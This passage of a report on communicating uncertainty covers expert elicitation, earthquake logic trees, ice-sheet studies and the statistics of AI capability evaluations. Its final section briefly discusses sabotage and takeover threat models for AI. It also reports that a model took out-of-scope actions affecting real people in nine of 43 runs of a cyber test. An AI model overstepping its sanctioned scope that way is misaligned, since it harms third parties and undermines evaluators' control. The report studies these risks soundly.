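Intelligence agencies try to help such readers by attaching a level of confidence to their judgments. In 2002 American analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its programs for weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that nobody could tell what this meant. The analysts might have thought the claim 90% likely, or only 60% likely but with wide agreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser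 would keep the probability separate and divide confidence into three parts:

- how far the estimate rests on reliable evidence about the case, instead of on prior assumptions
- how widely reasonable people could disagree about it
- how much it might change with further study, given the time and resources available

The last part, which they call responsiveness to new information, is close to the uncertainty label proposed earlier. It can differ from the other two parts. For example, there is little direct evidence about whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, and experts can reasonably disagree, but more study might barely change the estimate before a decision is due.

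Obama's decision shows why this matters. When officials first told him about the compound in the fall of 2010, he asked them to find out more. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to do so, and waiting increased the danger that bin Laden would leave. The head of the Central Intelligence Agency's bin Laden team put the probability that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed since the fall, and that change was decisive.

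The researchers tested the idea on 223 national security professionals at the National War College, a school for mid-career officers and officials. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage case, analysts gave a 60% or 75% probability that the hostages were in a certain compound. The text also described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts' disagreement as minimal or significant, and the estimate as likely or unlikely to change substantially with more investigation. The researchers assigned these versions at random and gave participants no training in what the descriptions meant.

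All four pieces of information influenced the participants' answers. Whether the estimate could change affected their wish to gather more information at least twice as much as it affected their views on whether to approve the plan, whether acting would be ethical and whether they could defend it to the public. The table gives their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision-makers should gather more information first.

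| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Learning that more study was unlikely to help made participants much more willing to act when the analysts mostly agreed. It made little difference when the analysts disagreed, and that small difference could be due to chance. This is a problem for AI, where expert estimates of the risk of the same catastrophe can differ by a factor of hundreds. Officials may want to wait for the experts to agree even after reading that no available study would bring their estimates closer together.

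Ordinary people can also supply this kind of information. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence. They gave the three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns. For example, they thought further study was especially unlikely to change their forecasts of whether Congress would pass gun control legislation that year. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that such effects may not be the same size in real decisions, where officials face many other pressures, as in a survey.

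### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Experts may leave uncertainty out because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

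On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 without any stated uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust in the figure by more than chance could explain. Trust in the people who wrote the report was about 4.6 with or without the range and 4.2 with the sentence. Across the first four experiments combined, ranges did slightly lower trust in the figures, but sentences lowered it more than three times as much.

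The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website. Some readers of an article about unemployment saw a rate of 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as the other readers did. In another experiment, on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. This is encouraging for stating uncertainty about AI risk, which is also contested.

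Poorly chosen wording can still reduce public trust. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain. Some of the IPCC's terms made respondents think that scientists were "divided" or that predictions were "extreme or implausible".

All of this favors giving numbers in an uncertainty label, but readers may need help interpreting them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain it was hardly changed. Without context, they couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. The ranges were also modest, at about 5% either side of the figure in the first experiment, whereas an estimate of AI risk might run from 0.1% to 10%. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating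 uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, were unsure whether the earlier findings would hold even for COVID-19, a subject full of uncertainties, so it isn't safe to assume that they hold for AI.

### Delay, resignation and convenient labels

One worry is that the label "open question" will become a reason to delay action, as research did for the tobacco industry. In 1954, faced with growing evidence that smoking caused cancer, American tobacco companies placed newspaper advertisements promising to fund research into tobacco and health, and they kept selling cigarettes while the research went on. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

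The War College experiment confirms that people who learn that an estimate could change are more willing to wait. Waiting is sometimes the right choice. In 2007 American analysts were almost certain that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was part of a weapons program, but they had little direct evidence. President Bush decided not to bomb it, partly because he had good opportunities to learn more and the reactor there was years from producing material for a weapon. Waiting carried little risk for him, whereas Obama risked losing bin Laden if he waited. A company can't make the same argument for delaying safeguards on an AI model that people are already using, because the risk continues while the company studies it.

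The evidence is thinner on whether readers give up on a risk when they learn that it is inherently random, but it suggests that they don't. In related research that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, investors who saw the stock market as more random protected themselves against chance by spreading their money more widely, while those who saw it as more knowable traded more often. Investors know that diversification works, but readers of an AI risk estimate may not know of any comparable protection. A label that calls a risk random should therefore also mention safeguards that would reduce it.

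Blame may be a more serious problem than resignation. Ülkümen and colleagues report that people who see an outcome as random tend to call a wrong forecast unlucky, while those who see it as knowable blame the forecaster. In unpublished experiments, participants thought a company was more likely to fire an executive for a wrong forecast if she had said she was "70% sure" that sales would increase than if she had said there was "a 70% chance" they would. An AI company that expects criticism after an accident therefore has a motive to describe the risk beforehand as a matter of chance.

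Companies may already choose their words this way. Some of the same researchers examined transcripts of more than 1,000 companies' earnings calls with investors. Executives used more words associated with randomness, such as "chance" and "probability", when earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts, and more words associated with knowledge, such as "sure" and "model", when earnings beat them. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies attribute success to knowledge and failure to luck. It doesn't prove that executives were being strategic, since bad luck may have caused some of the shortfalls, and these data are also unpublished.

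A company could also pick a convenient label without intending to mislead anyone. Kutej and Rass find that analysts often choose a method for representing uncertainty without explaining why. The five fields proposed earlier would make such a choice easier to challenge.

None of these experiments tested such labels on estimates of AI risk. Researchers could easily adapt Friedman and Zeckhauser's design by giving officials the same 5% estimate for an AI model and randomly labeling it an open question, inherent randomness or neither. Some officials would also see the full five fields. The officials would then choose whether to allow the release, delay it or require more safeguards. If those who read "open question" chose delay even when the study would take ten years, or those who read "inherent randomness" asked for fewer safeguards, the short labels would be harmful.

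## Asking experts for each kind of uncertainty

An analyst can label the two kinds of uncertainty in an estimate only if the experts described them separately. Most surveys ask for a single probability, which combines what the experts don't know with what they consider chance. Formal expert elicitation can separate the two, though it takes more work. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure and calls elicitation one of the only options for bringing scientific knowledge together when a policy can't wait for conclusive evidence.

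### How the procedure works

The organizers first choose the experts. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), a study of how much melting ice will raise sea level, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues looked for scientists who had published on the subject in about the previous five years. They tried to balance age, gender and specialty, and avoided inviting several people from one research group. In their experience, six experts are about the minimum, and going beyond 20 adds little. They invited 31, and 22 took part.

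The organizers then define each quantity precisely enough that someone could, in principle, check the answer. They might ask "How many millimeters will runoff from Greenland add to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C?" rather than "How badly will Greenland melt?" Experts can still misread such specific questions. Two of the 22 misunderstood a definition or a baseline, and Bamber and colleagues had to leave out their answers.

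The choice of quantity can also separate ignorance from chance. Suppose the organizers want to know how often a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds. If they ask for the probability that the next attempt succeeds, an expert who answers "4%" might know the success rate well or might be guessing. If they instead ask how many of 1,000 attempts would succeed, she might say about 40, but possibly as few as 10 or as many as 150. With a true rate of 4%, chance would typically move the count by only about six either way, so nearly all of her range comes from not knowing the rate. Whether any particular attempt succeeds is the inherently random part. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* likewise recommends asking about quantities that the expert might observe directly.

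Experts usually give their answers as percentiles. If an expert gives 10, 40 and 150 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 10, an even chance it is below 40, and a 5% chance it is above 150. Many organizers ask for the low and high values first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Experts discuss the questions before answering them, afterward, or both. The ice-sheet experts discussed the questions and then answered them privately, which took six to eight hours. The next day they saw the combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

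Finally, the organizers combine the answers. The easiest method is to average the experts' percentiles, but this can produce a range that none of the experts believe. Suppose one expert is sure that a value lies between 0 and 10, and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of about 45 to 55, which both consider impossible. Averaging their distributions keeps both ranges and gives each half the probability. Two other researchers had averaged percentiles from an earlier round of the ice-sheet study. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke then tested the method on 33 past studies in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (2016). In 18 of those studies, the resulting ranges missed the true values more often than chance could easily explain.

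### Cooke's classical model

An average of experts' distributions can weight every expert equally or give more weight to those who judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), developed the best-known method of the second kind, the classical model, in the 1980s. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe it as fairly demanding to carry out.

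The experts answer test questions as well as the real ones. Each test question is from their field, and the experts don't know the answer, but the organizers do or soon will. In the earlier ice-sheet round, one test question was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost, on average, in 2009–2010.

Each expert then gets a calibration score, which measures how well her percentiles match the true answers. In the long run, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, give the formula for comparing these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s, over n questions:

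D = 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as D if the expert's percentiles were right. (It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) For 20 questions, the formula gives these results:

| True values in the four intervals | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
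| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

The expert in the last row is overconfident. Her 90% ranges should contain about 18 of the 20 true values but contain only 12.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares her distribution with a flat one over an interval wide enough to hold all the experts' answers:

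information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here, r is the share of that interval between each pair of neighboring percentiles. Suppose experts estimate the percentage of novices who will complete a laboratory task, and the interval runs from 0 to 100. An expert whose percentiles are 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because they match those of a flat distribution. An expert whose percentiles are 20, 30 and 40 scores about 1.16.

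An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. With a cutoff, experts can expect the most weight in the long run only if they state the percentiles they really believe. A teaching example in TU Delft's *The information score of the DM* has three experts, whose scores lead to these weights:

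| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | Less than 0.01% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 43% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 57% |

Expert A gave the narrowest ranges but was wrong so often that he gets almost no weight. C gets more weight than B, despite a lower calibration score, because her ranges were much narrower. Suppose A, B and C put the chance that some risk exceeds a limit at 1%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average is about 19%, compared with 14% if all three had equal weight.

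### Whether the weights help

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies that used the model. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study when the combined forecasts were scored on the same questions that had set the weights. This is a weak test because the weights were already fitted to those questions. Checking the forecasts of the real quantities would be better, but researchers rarely learn those values. Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about one time in 1,000.

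Earlier checks were less favorable. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast on the missing question.

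Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against his method, and gives the example of a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the forecast for tails drops to 32%, and the procedure then scores that forecast on the tail it removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. This is a good objection to the earlier checks, but it doesn't by itself show that performance weighting is better.

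People also disagree about what "better" means. Colson and Cooke found that, on new questions, performance weighting was somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting but about twice as informative. It scored higher overall because the score multiplies calibration by informativeness. Someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weighting, which gives wider ranges. But performance weighting also seems to give more accurate single estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of an equally weighted combination improved predictions by 29%, and taking the median of a performance-weighted one improved them by 43%.

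The choice of how to weight experts' answers can greatly affect an estimate. In a trial run with nine ice-sheet experts, the average projected contribution to sea level by 2100, with 3 °C of warming, was 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should explain how the analysts combined the answers.

The Sheffield method (SHELF) doesn't use test questions or weight experts by performance. Experts give their judgments privately, then discuss why they differ. With a facilitator's help, they agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion could reasonably hold, even if it isn't exactly what any of them believes. This suits subjects that lack good test questions, but a single agreed distribution can hide a disagreement that would matter to a funder or regulator. Little evidence exists for choosing between such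 methods. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical support for the recommendations on almost every choice an organizer has to make.

### Logic trees for earthquakes

Earthquake-hazard studies for nuclear sites are the fullest example of labeling the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In the 1980s, two large studies of sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated how to prevent this. Its most important conclusion was that such differences came from the procedures analysts followed rather than from technical matters (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, American nuclear operators used the committee's procedure to reassess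 the earthquake hazard at their plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version of the SSHAC process. In the more thorough studies, a team of experts collects the data, hears advocates of rival theories debate at a workshop, and builds a model. A separate panel reviews the work throughout. The team must judge the evidence of the whole field, and the organizers expect its members to learn during the project. According to the commission, other kinds of expert elicitation assume that the experts arrive ready to answer.

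The team puts chance into probability distributions, for example for when earthquakes happen and how large they are. It puts competing theories into a logic tree, with a branch for each theory and a weight for how credible the team finds it. Here is a tree with two branches and invented numbers:

| | The fault is nearly inactive | The fault is active | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 70% | 30% | |
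| Yearly chance of damaging shaking | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.037% |
| Chance over 50 years | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

Geologists might find out which theory is right by digging trenches across the fault and dating past earthquakes. The 50-year estimate would then change from 1.8% to either 0.5% or 4.9%. They still wouldn't know whether an earthquake will strike in those 50 years, so that part of the uncertainty would remain.

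By the variance formula, only about 2% of the uncertainty in this example is reducible, because whether a rare event happens is mostly luck under either theory. But learning which theory is right could nearly triple the estimate or cut it by more than two-thirds. For rare catastrophes, including those AI might cause, the estimate under each theory is therefore more useful than the reducible share of the variance.

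Real trees have many more branches, for questions such as how large an earthquake the fault could produce and how quickly shaking weakens with distance. Each path through the tree gives its own hazard estimate. Analysts can then calculate how much each question contributes to the spread among these estimates, and the commission's guidelines include a chart showing these contributions. Such a chart provides much of the information needed for an uncertainty label because it shows which questions are most worth studying, but it doesn't show how much a study would cost or how long it would take.

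The weights are the hardest part to check. The commission acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range of theories, so it relies on the procedure and the review panel. It also tells teams to leave out theories they consider indefensible instead of giving them tiny weights. This keeps the tree manageable, but the tree doesn't account for theories that the team wrongly rejected or never thought of.

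The guidelines are also meant to prevent people from steering the result. If a plant's owner has already chosen a reactor certified for a certain level of shaking, the experts may drift toward estimates below that level. The commission therefore recommends showing the experts early results only relative to a base case, without the actual levels of shaking. AI companies could similarly wait until experts have finished before telling them whether their estimates would allow a model's release.

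### Variation that depended on location

Earthquakes of the same size at the same distance don't always shake the ground equally hard. Seismologists traditionally measured this variation by pooling records from many places, then treated all of it as random at each site. In 1999 John Anderson and James Brune pointed out that part of it comes from the ground under the site and the path the waves take to it, which can stay the same from one earthquake to the next. For example, a site on soft sediment may shake harder than average every time.

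Suppose the pooled records have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If permanent differences between sites account for a standard deviation of 0.3, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.4, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². An engineer wants to know how likely an earthquake is to exceed a limit that is 1.0 above the average on this scale:

| What the engineer knows about the site | Chance of exceeding the limit |
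|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% |
| It shakes 0.3 more than average | 4.0% |
| It is average | 0.6% |
| It shakes 0.3 less than average | 0.06% |

Until someone measures the site, the estimate is 2.3% whether she calls the differences between sites chance or missing knowledge. But if she calls them chance, she has no reason to install instruments, which could show that her site's risk is nearly twice the estimate or a small fraction of it.

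Analysts used this approach for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, where instruments had recorded two earthquakes. The site shook about 70% more than the standard models predicted at low frequencies and about 20% less at high ones. Two earthquakes are too few to establish how the site differs from the models, so the analysts kept some reducible uncertainty about it, but the adjustment still changed the average hazard significantly. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since published a technical document on location-specific models for nuclear installations, *Non-ergodic Ground Motion Models for Site Specific Seismic Hazard Assessment*.

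Studying a site doesn't always lower the estimate or make it more certain. At sites on thick, complicated layers of sediment, it raises new questions about how the ground behaves, and different methods of answering them can give very different results.

Pooled AI test results could hide similar patterns. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of all test prompts, the rate might be 1% for every kind of prompt, or 20% in one language and nearly zero in the others. An evaluator who treats the variation as chance would not check whether one language had a higher rate.

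### The ice-sheet study

Bamber and colleagues held their two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London. The experts estimated how snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did so for two paths of global temperature, which kept their judgments about ice separate from the question of how much the world will warm. They also answered 16 test questions. Only eight experts had calibration scores above 0.01, and the researchers based their main results on those eight. These were the combined estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100:

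| Warming by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 3 cm | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 7 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With other causes of sea level rise included, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the 95th percentile for 5 °C of warming was about 2.4 meters. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets' contribution under high emissions. The experts' corresponding range for a similar temperature went up to 94 cm.

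The researchers also asked how extreme outcomes were connected. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95th percentile, how likely was surface melting to exceed the expert's 95th percentile for melting? The answer would be 5% if the two were independent, but several experts thought that whatever caused one extreme would make the other more likely. Including such connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

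These results can be compared only roughly with an earlier round in 2012, because the questions and temperatures were different. In 2012, the 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution was 10 to 84 cm, with about 3.5 °C of warming. On the most comparable basis, the 2018 range was −5 to 73 cm for only 2 °C, and −1 to 170 cm for 5 °C. The experts had become less certain after six years of better models and more observations, partly because scientists had identified new ways for ice to collapse. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning". Oppenheimer and colleagues applied the term to ozone chemists, who had converged on a wrong answer rather than becoming less certain. Labeling the uncertainty in 2012 as something that would narrow by 2018 would have been wrong, even though the research was useful to anyone planning a sea wall.

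### What disagreement shows

The ice-sheet experts also said whether they thought the recent acceleration in ice loss was a natural fluctuation or a response to outside causes such as global warming. For Greenland, 18 of 22 thought outside causes were largely or entirely responsible. For West Antarctica, seven favored natural fluctuation, seven favored outside causes, and eight gave them equal weight. In effect, they disagreed about how much of the recent change to label as chance.

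When experts disagree about a fixed fact, at least one of them lacks knowledge, because they can't all be right, but a study may not be able to settle the question soon. For example, satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, too short a time to reveal their slower natural fluctuations, and nobody can speed up the collection of a longer record. Experts can also agree on the facts and still disagree because they interpret a definition differently.

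Experts can agree even when much remains to be learned. If every expert had given the same range of 7 to 178 cm, most of that range would still have come from missing knowledge about ice. An expert's range includes what she knows she doesn't know, so it would be a mistake to treat the differences between experts as reducible uncertainty and the width of each expert's range as inherent randomness.

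Disagreement and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* examined estimates of environmental risks to bays in New Zealand and found that experts who worked in groups agreed more but were less certain. An analyst who measured only disagreement would have concluded that the groups had reduced the uncertainty.

It would be more informative to ask each expert which study would change her estimate, by how much and how soon. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that even people without special training can judge how much their forecasts would change with more study. If two experts who disagree name the same experiment, a funder has a good reason to pay for it, but if neither can name one, their disagreement may last until the decision is due.

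### When not to ask

Experts are often overconfident, even about well-defined quantities. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites past estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron as examples. Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends warning experts about overconfidence and questioning them about the limits of their ranges, but it recognizes that people naturally underestimate what they don't know.

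Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University with decades of experience in expert elicitation, warned about its misuse in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He argued that some subjects have no experts in the relevant sense, because even the people who know most about them can't make informed predictions. He also warned against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Elicitation makes sense when the best available research still leaves too much uncertainty for a decision that has to be made soon. He was wary of averaging the answers of experts who have fundamentally different views of how the world works, since the average may not match any of those views.

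All three warnings apply to AI risk. Expert judgments are hard to rely on for events that have never happened and come from poorly understood processes, as *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes about sea level. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated expert estimates as one obstacle to building AI risk models.

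Test questions could help with some parts of the problem. For example, the organizers could ask experts to predict the results of a trial like Active Site's before publication. This would be a good test, since the median forecast of the novices' success rate in Active Site's trial was about five times too high. But an expert who predicts laboratory results well may have no special insight into how many people want to cause an outbreak. The organizers could give her answers extra weight on laboratory questions without doing so on questions about intent.

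## What dangerous-capability evaluations leave uncertain

Experts who estimate AI risk rely partly on tests of what AI models can do, and each step from a test to a safety claim adds uncertainty. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it had an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person that long. This matters for safety because a model that can't carry out long projects by itself would struggle to sabotage a company or take over its research. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible." METR (2026) reviewed that report in March and listed its own time-horizon measurement as part of its evidence.

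### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Its staff then do the capability elicitation, which means finding the tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance on a small practice set. Next, they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of computing budget. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

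chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success), and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model would have about an 80% chance of succeeding on a 1.2-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

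### Luck in individual runs

The same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The variance formula from earlier shows how much of the uncertainty in such a test comes from luck. Suppose the model has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks. Its average success rate is then 50%, and the variance of a single result is 0.25. Luck within tasks accounts for 0.083 of this, and differences between tasks account for 0.167. If an evaluator picks n tasks at random and runs each one k times, the standard error (the typical distance between her measured average and the true one) is:

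√((0.167 + 0.083/k) / n)

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.1 percentage points |
| 30 tasks, six runs each | 180 | 7.8 points |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 7.5 points |
| 180 tasks, one run each | 180 | 3.7 points |

Repeating the same tasks soon stops improving the estimate, but adding new tasks continues to improve it. An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same tasks and compare their results on each, so that an unusually hard selection affects both alike. However many runs she does, she can't know how the next attempt will turn out on a task that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

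Many evaluators leave out even this basic calculation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed tests of bias in AI hiring tools and found, in its analysis of commonly used measures, that researchers reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time.

Luck also matters when the behavior is uncommon. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organizations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. At that rate, the institute would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such behavior if it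 had stopped after five runs. More runs would narrow the interval for that test, but they wouldn't show how often the model does this in ordinary work.

### Sixty failures or six hundred

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 60 attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, an evaluator looks for the rate at which 60 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

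(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%

With 600 failures and no successes, the bound falls to about 0.5%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of attempts.

This bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 600 attempts are ten runs on each of 60 tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task, the repeats add no information. The evaluator can then conclude only that the model can do less than about 4.9% of tasks like these. Even a bound of 0.5% may not be reassuring, because at that rate 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success.

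More runs with the same tools and prompts also can't show what the model would do with better ones. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that better tools would raise the success rate to 10%, and an 80% chance that they would leave it at zero. Neither 60 nor 600 failures with the ordinary tools should change those estimates. But if she builds the better tools and the model fails another 60 times, her 20% should fall below 0.1%, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail 60 times in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

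METR's evaluation process takes at least one to two weeks, and only part of that time goes to capability elicitation. Users may spend months improving their tools after a model's release. An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty about what the first team missed by giving an independent team more time and money to improve the model's performance, and recording how the score rises with effort. If the score stops rising well before the budget runs out, the first team probably didn't miss much. Some uncertainty would remain about techniques nobody has invented yet.

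### Which tasks are in the test

Task selection is the largest source of uncertainty in time horizons, according to an analysis METR (2026) published in March. METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, to cover work that takes humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours.

To calculate an interval, a computer draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It refits the curve and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Shortly after joining METR, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. The suite had few very long tasks, so METR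 had little evidence about where the model would start to fail.

A few tasks could change the estimate substantially. When METR left out tasks that anyone can find online, its time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Training on these tasks could explain that, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

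Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became significantly narrower. About three weeks later, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which it lowered to 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake in its calculations. The interval was wide again because the new model was so much better than earlier ones.

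The shape of the curve adds structural uncertainty. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original curve had to be fairly flat to fit a few failures on easy tasks, which raised its predictions for hard ones. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. METR also found that other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. These results usually stayed inside the published interval, but only because it was already so wide. METR calculates the interval using one type of curve, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape.

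Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether human time measures difficulty for AI consistently across task lengths. His reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Researchers can compare curves by testing how well each predicts results on tasks left out of the fit, as both Fithian and METR did. But even a perfect curve for software tasks wouldn't show whether those tasks adequately represent the dangerous work a safety claim is about.

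### How long the tasks take people

Human baselines, the times people take to complete tasks, are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When no one has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Timing more people reduces the uncertainty, and by METR's figures, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

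These errors can bias the horizon as well as make it noisier. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest, so a model that completes them looks more capable than it is. One correction would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

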